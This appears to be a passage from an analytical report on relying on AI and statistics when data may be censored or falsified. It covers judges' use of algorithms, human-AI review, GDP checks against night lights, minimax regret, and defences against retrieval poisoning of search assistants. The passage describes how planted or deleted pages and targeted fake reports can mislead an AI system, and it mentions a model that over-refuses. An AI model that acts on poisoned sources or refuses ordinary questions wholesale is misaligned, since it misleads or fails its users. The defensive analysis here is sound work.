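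Accountability gives people a motive but no evidence. A minister who could lose her job for ignoring an epidemic may ask more questions. But accountability can also lead officials to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* points out that the public can see the mistake when a released defendant fails to appear in court, but not when a judge jails someone who would have appeared. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to jail more defendants.

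An algorithm can change how a judge decides by giving the judge something else to blame for mistakes. The economist Alex Albright studied a setting in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Her findings are consistent with the recommendations making mistakes less damaging to judges. If falsified records made a dangerous defendant look safe, a judge could follow the recommendation and later blame the algorithm.

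Greater public scrutiny didn't make judges more accurate either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. People may still want a human to answer for a decision and hear an appeal against it, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate.

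### Where people do worse

People are less consistent than formulas. The same judge may treat similar defendants differently from one day to the next. Suppose a doctor follows a rule that is right 80% of the time, but in one case in ten she does the opposite, only because she is tired or in a bad mood. She will be right only 74% of the time. A program that applied her rule without the lapses would be six percentage points more accurate.

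But a formula's consistency is a weakness when someone deliberately falsifies the data. Someone who learns the exact rule can prepare a false record that just satisfies it, and the same record will pass everywhere the formula is used. A hundred doctors with different habits are harder to fool all at once, provided that they judge separately and don't all share the same blind spot.

People also can't read as much as a program can. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 20 working weeks to read returns from 10,000 districts. She would have to look at a sample, and could easily miss a pattern that appears only when the returns are side by side, such as 60 clinics reporting identical figures every week. A program is more likely to find that pattern, though she might understand its significance better.

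People also tend to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A propagandist can exploit this by repeating a claim in many places. A program that counts each original report once is less vulnerable to such repetition, but language models are susceptible too.

These comparisons change when a person reads only the documents that the system has read. An official in the capital who never visits the district has no observations of his own. He can use what he knows about liars only if the documents identify their sources. Fear of losing his job may make him read more carefully, but careful reading can't recover what a censor removed. He is still inconsistent and slow, and still exposed to every repeated claim. The third step of the argument then depends entirely on his ability to spot falsehoods by reading, which in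 the headline experiments ranged from good to barely better than guessing.

### When people and AI decide together

Grove and Meehl argue that using both a model and human judgement doesn't resolve the dispute, because somebody still has to decide how to combine the facts in each case. If a model predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the parole board thinks he won't, the board can't follow both.

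Combining human and AI judgement has also disappointed in experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of research from before today's strongest models, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are better at judging when to rely on the AI.

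A model that beats doctors on ordinary cases may do worse than they do on a subject where an opponent has corrupted its data. Doctors could then improve on its answers, but only if they realised that the subject had been targeted.

The news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed shows how wrong advice spreads through a group. In each of 480 sequences of 11 people, each person judged a story, saw what earlier people had decided, and then gave a final verdict. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw the AI's prediction before forming an impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell well below 50% in both sets of sequences with AI, compared with around 54% in those without it.

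This happened even though people gave the AI too little weight overall. A prediction that is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds by three. An impression that is right 51.5% of the time multiplies them by only 1.06, so it takes about 18 independent impressions to equal one AI prediction. But when people saw the AI's prediction after forming their own view, they gave it about half as much weight as their own impression. They treated it as equal to between three and four other people's verdicts, or about six if they saw it first. A minority gave it more weight than their own impression and followed it.

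Advice to trust AI less would therefore have made these participants less accurate on average, and advice to trust it more would have made the AI's mistakes harder to correct. They needed a way to recognise the quarter of cases in which the AI was wrong.

Lu and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically. Suppose each person's own impression is right 70% of the time, and people judge in turn after seeing the AI's prediction and all earlier verdicts. If they treat the AI as more reliable than themselves, the first person follows it, so later people can learn nothing about his own impression from his verdict. Everyone after him is in the same position and also follows the AI, so the crowd is right exactly when the AI is right.

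If people instead treat the AI as somewhat less reliable than themselves, the first person follows his own impression. If he agrees with the AI, their combined weight persuades everyone after him. If he disagrees, the second person also follows her own impression. If she disagrees with the AI too, everyone after her rejects its answer, and if she agrees, the process starts again with the next person. When the AI is wrong, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that two people in a row disagree with it and a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the process starts again. The crowd therefore corrects the AI's mistake 62% of the time (0.49/0.79), but it also overturns the AI's answer 11% of the time when the AI is right.

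In this example, following the AI gives better results only if it is right more than 84.5% of the time. If following a wrong prediction does five times as much harm as overriding a right one, the AI has to be right more than 96% of the time. These thresholds apply to the AI's accuracy on the question at hand, but users usually know only its average accuracy. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. When the data behind an AI with a good reputation have just been corrupted, the AI is weak but people still believe it is strong.

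Relying on AI may also erode the skills people would need to take over from it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that could become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI to help find these growths, the doctors found them less often without it than they had before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But if AI was the cause, a hospital that switches off a compromised system can't assume its doctors will perform as well as they did before using it.

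### When the AI supplies the reviewer's evidence

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI's recommendations. The approval is informative only if the reviewer is noticeably more likely to approve a right recommendation than a wrong one.

Suppose an AI system is right in 80% of cases. A reviewer who reads only its summary approves 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, because the summary makes both look well supported. His approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to just under 82%. Another reviewer, who gets her evidence elsewhere, approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Her approval raises that probability to about 95%. An organisation that records only that a person signed off each decision can't tell the two reviewers apart.

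Adding more reviewers doesn't help if they all depend on the same AI, because their approvals, like copied news reports, add no independent evidence. Lu and colleagues show that an observer who treats each verdict from such a group as new evidence becomes more confident with every additional person, without limit. A ministry could make the same mistake if ten officials sign off on a report that they know only from the same automated summary.

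They suggest giving different users different AI predictions, which kept the crowd better informed in their simulations. Their analysis assumes that the predictions are independent, but five models trained on the same falsified statistics would tend to make the same mistake.

Reading the documents behind a summary is better than reading the summary alone, but it catches only some errors. For example, the assistant that denied a chemical leak did so because the authorities had deleted all eight local reports and left two official denials. A reviewer who reads its answer would find it clear and well sourced. If she opened the two cited pages, she could confirm that the assistant had represented them correctly, and she would catch any invented quotation. But she would still have no reason to think there was a leak. To find out, she would have to phone someone who lives near the factory or send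 an inspector.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it, and lists distorted information among the ways the loop can fail. A rule that a person must make the final decision protects only the deciding step. The reviewer in the chemical-leak case has full authority to order an evacuation, but everything she has read weighs against ordering one.

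## What makes reliance justified when data are suspect

Relying on a system whose data may be compromised requires four conditions, each of which a user can test. One is outside evidence that whoever compromised the data could not control. In the chemical-leak case, a call to someone who lives near the factory would have helped the reviewer, because whoever deleted the local reports had no control over what the neighbours could smell.

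| Condition | How to test it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence lies outside the manipulator's reach | Find a measurement that the suspect party can't alter, and compare it with the data | The sources can only confirm one another |
| The corruption has a limit or a known form | State the largest share that could be false or missing, and check a trusted sample | Any answer is compatible with the data |
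| Errors show soon enough to correct | Measure how long the user takes to notice when the data go bad | The same mistake repeats and its costs add up |
| The system can report that it doesn't know | Delete the evidence on a subject and ask about it | Missing evidence turns into a confident denial |

Whether the four conditions are met depends on the decision. A health agency may meet them all when it decides where to send doctors but fail the third when it decides whether to demolish a contaminated hospital.

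### Measurements from outside

Economic statistics illustrate the first condition. A government compiles its own figure for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, and looks better if the figure grows quickly. It has much less control over how bright the country looks at night from space. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the two.

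According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* uses data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez took GDP from the World Bank, the brightness of lights from American military weather satellites, and ratings of political freedom from Freedom House. He then estimated how much reported GDP rises when lights grow brighter by a given amount, and whether this differs between democracies and autocracies.

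Suppose lights grow by 10% in two countries, and the democracy reports economic growth of 3% while the autocracy reports 4.05%. If the true link between lights and output is the same in both, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35%. Martinez found roughly this overstatement for autocracies on average. At that rate, true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%, and a lender who required 2.5% would approve the country based on its official figure even though its true growth was too low. In an interview, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022), Martinez says that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period were democracies according to official figures, compared with ten after his adjustment.

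The result depends on the link between light and output being the same in autocracies and democracies. Autocracies might produce more output per unit of light, for instance because they have different industries. Martinez found that the difference remained after he accounted for many country characteristics, including economic structure and level of development. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the time after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. The exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. He found none in the figures for international trade, which trading partners also record. Lying would explain that pattern more easily than a different mix of industries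 would.

Gibson, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a more technical objection to the lights data in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*. The older satellites, the kind Martinez used, were designed to detect clouds for air force weather forecasts. They blur light over at least 25 square kilometres and miss dim places altogether. A newer sensor detected light in 77% of the North Korean counties that appeared entirely dark in the older data. Lights also predict differences between places far better than changes over time, such as the growth Martinez studied. Newer sensors may not solve the problem for farming, since they did not consistently improve predictions across 1,460 rural Chinese counties.

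Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci (2026), in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement*, explain how noise could distort a comparison like Martinez's. The noisier the lights, the weaker their measured link with output. If satellites tracked growth less well in democracies, the link would look weaker there, and autocracies would seem to exaggerate their growth even if they reported it honestly. They also found that the link varies between countries. It is close to one-for-one in Italy and the United States but well below that in Indonesia and Kenya, so they recommend calibrating it locally. Still, noise alone would not easily explain why the trade figures showed no sign of exaggeration. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, built a corrected series of lights that tracks local development over time better than the raw one, and repeating Martinez's comparison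 with it would be a useful check.

The evidence that autocracies exaggerate their growth is good, but the 35% estimate is less certain. It is also an average measured against democracies, so it leaves out any exaggeration that both share. An analyst who divided every autocracy's reported growth by 1.35 would correct too much for a country that reports honestly and too little for one that exaggerates more than average.

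Night-time lights can also help check reported GDP within one country. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses China's national figures to estimate how lights relate to GDP, then uses that relationship to predict GDP in individual prefectures. Reported local GDP exceeded the prediction by about 2.3 percentage points on average between 2011 and 2019. If the national figures are inflated too, the true gap is probably wider.

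An outside measurement may not stay outside. If lenders set interest rates by satellite image, a finance ministry could leave the street lamps on.

### Choosing within a range

Even a good check often leaves a range of possible values, such as the ranges Manski's method gives for missing data. Suppose a health agency knows only that the probability of an outbreak in a silent district is between 0.01 and 0.09. If acting means a loss of 4 and an outbreak without action means a loss of 100, the agency should act when the probability is above 0.04 and wait when it is below. The range includes values on both sides of 0.04, so it doesn't settle which to do.

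One way to choose is to compare regrets. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines the regret of an action as the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest.

| | If the probability is 0.01 | If the probability is 0.09 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
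| Act | Costs 4, when waiting would cost 1 | Costs 4, the best available | 3 |
| Wait | Costs 1, the best available | Costs 9, when acting would cost 4 | 5 |

The agency should therefore act. Intermediate probabilities don't change this, because each action's regret is largest at one end of the range. The rule is equivalent to acting if the midpoint of the range (here 0.05) is above the threshold. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives the same rule for medical treatments when the data only bound the chance that a patient benefits.

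Minimax regret is less cautious than preparing for the worst. If the range were 0.01 to 0.06, the loss from waiting could reach 6 and the loss from acting would always be 4, so an agency that looked only at the worst outcome would act. But its largest regret would be 3 if it acted and 2 if it waited, so an agency using minimax regret would wait.

An agency with many districts can also act in some and wait in the others. Suppose that, with the original range, it acts in five-eighths of them. Its average cost is then 2.875 if the probability is 0.01 and 5.875 if it is 0.09. Each is 1.875 above the best possible cost for that probability, which is a smaller regret than acting everywhere. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) allows for rules of this kind, which assign treatment with some probability. Residents of the districts where the agency waits may reasonably ask why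 nobody protected them, since their districts looked no safer.

A precise average can also hide a range of rates. Suppose the agency knows that exactly 4% of all districts have outbreaks, but not that the rate is 0% in half the districts and 8% in the other half. Treating all districts alike costs an average of 4 per district whether or not the agency acts, while acting only in the half with the 8% rate would cost 2. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows that, with two groups, the regret from using the overall probability is greatest when that probability is at the threshold and the groups are at opposite extremes, as in this example.

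Bayesians object that minimax regret ignores how likely each value of the probability is. If the agency has good reason to think the probability is about 0.02, waiting has an expected loss of about 2, while acting has a loss of 4. Bayesians see no reason to accept the larger loss to guard against a value of 0.09 that hardly anyone believes.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) grants that the Bayesian approach may be compelling when a decision-maker has a credible prior. Manipulated data often leave people without one. In the earlier example, where nobody knew the censorship rate, a prior that treated all rates up to 90% as equally likely gave a probability of 0.052, and one that stopped at 50% gave 0.032. Those two priors lead to opposite decisions, and nothing in the reports favours either. An agency that uses minimax regret doesn't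 have to pick one, and it knows that the loss from acting can't exceed the loss from the best choice by more than 3.

Minimax regret still requires the agency to choose the ends of the range. Lowering the top from 0.09 to 0.06 reversed the decision, and the agency's evidence for the top may be no better than its evidence for a prior. In this example, minimax regret also leads to the same decision as a Bayesian analysis that treats the two ends as equally likely. It is most useful when people disagree about the prior but can agree on the ends of the range. If they can't agree on those either, the second condition has failed.

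### How soon errors have to show

A user can sometimes rely on data that will eventually go bad, if he notices in time. In the outbreak example with the cheap precaution, trusting clean reports cost 1.06 per district, acting everywhere cost 4, and trusting censored reports cost 8.21. Suppose these are weekly costs. An agency that trusts the reports saves 2.94 per district in each clean week, compared with acting everywhere, and loses 4.21 in each week of unnoticed censorship. If the censorship starts after 20 clean weeks, the agency has already saved 58.8 per district, so it still comes out ahead if it notices within about 14 weeks.

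An agency could notice censorship much sooner by sending doctors each week to 20 randomly chosen districts that reported no outbreaks. With clean data, the chance that two or more of those districts have an outbreak is 0.6%. If censors are removing 80% of reports, the chance is 51%. An agency that treated two or more outbreaks in a week as an alarm would probably catch the censorship within two weeks, and would have a false alarm about once every three years.

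This works because the doctors report to the agency. If the agency waited for death certificates issued by the same ministry that censors the reports, the records would look fine however long it waited.

Some mistakes can't be corrected. An air strike can't be undone, so the planners who relied on an outdated record of the school in Minab would have needed to check it before the strike. When a decision is irreversible, whether reliance is justified depends more on the other three conditions.

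### Answering from each source separately

Search assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answer from retrieved documents. They usually give the language model all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can affect the whole answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a system that divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one group.

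A simple vote shows how this can give a guarantee. Suppose an assistant reads ten passages separately. Six support the right answer and four don't address the question. If an attacker gets two false passages into the results and each displaces a correct one, the right answer still wins by four votes to two. With three false passages, the vote is tied. The assistant is therefore safe against two false passages, whatever they contain and even if the attacker knows how the vote works.

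Xiang and colleagues could prove a minimum quality of answer in this sense for only some of their test questions. If only one passage supports the right answer, as in a data void, two false passages outvote it.

Reading pages separately also reduces accuracy. Suppose one page names the owner of a construction company, and another mentions that he is the mayor's brother. A model that reads them together can tell a user that the company belongs to the mayor's family, but if it reads each page alone it will miss the connection, and no way of combining its answers will reliably restore it.

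Giving a model larger sets of texts makes it easier to combine facts, but also makes each set more likely to include a falsehood. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three texts from the eight that a search returns, so the model can connect facts from different pages. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is false, and 35 of the 56 possible sets (62.5%) avoid it. If the model read the texts one at a time, seven of eight readings (87.5%) would avoid it. With two false texts, only 20 of the 56 sets avoid both.

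*RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes its own consensus method, also describes AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG has the language model write down what it already knows, compares this with the retrieved pages, notes where they conflict, and answers according to how reliable each source seems. What the model learned in training may help against recently planted pages, but it won't help if the question is about an event too recent to be in the training text, or if that text contained the same propaganda. In medicine, a verified database like the one Alber's team used to screen answers could serve the same purpose.

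The guarantees assume a limit on the number of false passages, but a single operation such as the Pravda network can publish the same claim on about 150 sites. An assistant should therefore group passages by owner or original source before counting them, if it can identify either. The guarantees also cover only passages that an attacker adds. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts defences by whether they work during retrieval, reranking or answer writing, or afterwards, when someone traces a bad answer back to its documents. Defences at these stages cannot restore a page that a censor has deleted.

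### Provenance and source weighting

A provenance record shows who published a document or image, when, and how anyone has changed it since. A digital signature lets readers check that nobody has altered the record. Such a record would have shown that the fake *Le Point* video in NPR's test didn't come from the magazine, and it can help an assistant count copies of a story as one source. It doesn't show whether the content is true, since a ministry can sign a false death toll.

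Provenance records can reveal deletion. If every clinic numbers its weekly reports and publishes the latest number, an agency that receives reports 41, 42 and 45 knows that two are missing. It can then treat the gap as missing data instead of good news. Officials who control the clinics could still avoid detection by stopping reports before anyone numbers them.

A rule that favours signed documents also leads assistants to give less weight to evidence from the people whom the censor has frightened most. A nurse who photographs a full cholera ward, for example, may not dare to sign the picture.

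Source weighting, which gives more influence to sources that have been right before, is better than counting every page equally. But a dishonest source can build a good record by being accurate on subjects where others would catch a lie. Martinez found that autocracies exaggerated their public investment figures but not their trade figures, so a system that judged an autocracy's statistics office by its trade figures might wrongly trust its investment figures. A source therefore needs a separate weight for each kind of claim, and its accuracy on claims that outsiders can check is weak evidence of its accuracy on claims they can't.

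Someone also has to decide which sources count as trusted. At present, the companies that build assistants and search engines largely do this, sometimes with help from raters such as NewsGuard. If most people in a country get their news from two or three assistants, leaving a newspaper off those assistants' lists cuts it off from many readers. That is censorship even if the company only meant to keep out spam. A government can also write the list. A developer who copied Baidu Baike's rule of accepting only government media on sensitive subjects would get answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown that were consistent and well sourced but badly wrong.

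Mistakes in such a list tend to last because the assistant doesn't see the evidence that would correct them. If it never reads a local news site, it can't learn that the site was right about the chemical leak. The company could check a random sample of claims from excluded sites each month and readmit the sites that do well. It could also publish the list with its reasons, let sites appeal, and let users see what was left out. Lowering a site's weight is safer than removing it, because users can still find an event that only that site reported. These steps give outsiders a way to show that the list is wrong, though they don't make it neutral.

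### When a system should decline to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer because its evidence is poor. The benefit depends on what the user does next. Suppose a wrong answer costs a hospital £100 and asking a specialist costs £5. The hospital should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%, so the assistant should abstain above that point. This is the action threshold again, and it still requires calibrated probabilities. An assistant that is 99% confident in an answer based on corrupted sources will not abstain, because its estimated chance of error is only 1%.

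Developers also have to count needless refusals, since a model can avoid falsehoods by refusing almost everything, as MediPhi did. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) made a language model check each premise of a mathematical problem against the evidence before solving it. The model caught 89.8% of the false premises that the researchers had inserted and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the sound ones. The second figure matters because a model that flagged every premise would also catch all the false ones. Mathematical premises are easier to check than news, however, and the test used a single model that was already fairly hard to mislead. Forced checking can also do harm. In a separate test on diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, a similar procedure greatly improved a model that often failed to finish its reasoning, but it took about 0.09 to 0.12 off the scores,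 on a scale from 0 to 1, of two models that had been answering reliably.

An abstention is more useful when the system gives its reason, because users can then decide what to do next. If the system found no reports, they can send someone to look. If the reports conflict, they can find out who wrote them, and if all the reports come from one ministry, they can look for one from another source.

Manipulators can also exploit abstention, because they may need only to create doubt. A drug company that wants doctors to ignore a real side effect can publish enough contrary pages for an assistant to call the evidence mixed, and many doctors will then keep prescribing the drug. An assistant that answers "I don't know" should therefore include a rule for what to do in the meantime. If a blood test is cheap and the side effect is serious, minimax regret may favour testing the patient while the question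 is open.

### A stress test for corrupted data

An organisation can find out how much corruption a decision tolerates by damaging a copy of its own data. It needs past records whose true outcomes it has verified independently. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the system on the sound copy and record what it decides and what those decisions would have cost.
2. Add fabricated records to 1% of cases, then 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, retraining the system each time if it learns from those records.
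3. Go back to the sound copy and delete records in the same rising amounts.
4. Note where decisions change, and where relying on the system becomes more expensive than ignoring it.

The outbreak example shows what the results might look like. The agency acts where there is a report and waits where there is none. The table gives the amount of corruption at which the agency would do better to ignore the data.

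| Damage to the copy | Acting costs 4 | Acting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete reports at random | 33% of reports | Never |
| Delete only true reports | 32% of true reports | 80% of true reports |
| Plant reports in silent districts at random | Never | 21% of silent districts |

The test supplies only the tolerance. To learn how much corruption there really is, the agency still needs a trusted sample.

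For a language model, the fabricated material should all support one consistent story, because random errors partly cancel out. The tester should score the model's actions as well as its answers to direct questions, given the audit gap that Tian and Rizoiu found. With a search assistant, the tester can save the ten pages about the chemical leak and delete the eight local ones one at a time. At some point the assistant will stop reporting a leak. A good assistant will then report that it has found only official denials, instead of claiming that there was no leak.

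Passing the test doesn't protect the agency from an opponent who adapts. The planted reports in the table are spread evenly, but an opponent would put them where they would have the most effect. Suppose he cares about one region with 200 of the 10,000 districts. It has 20 outbreaks, and with clean data the agency would receive 28 reports from it, 19 of them true. He plants reports in 86 of the region's 172 silent districts. The chance that a report from the region is true is now only 17%, so the expensive action is no longer worthwhile there. He has corrupted 1% of the country's silent districts, although the agency could tolerate 21% according to the test.

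Testing each region separately would catch this attack, but the opponent could then concentrate on one disease or one week. He may also learn the tolerance if the agency publishes it, or corrupt the verified records that the test starts from. A proof like RobustRAG's is stronger in one respect, because it covers every possible attack within its limit, including ones nobody has thought of. But the opponent can choose to exceed that limit, and the proof then no longer applies.

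The agency can make its test harder by hiring people to play the opponent and letting them choose what to corrupt. If they fail to change the decision, the agency has learned that those people couldn't change it with the time and money they had.
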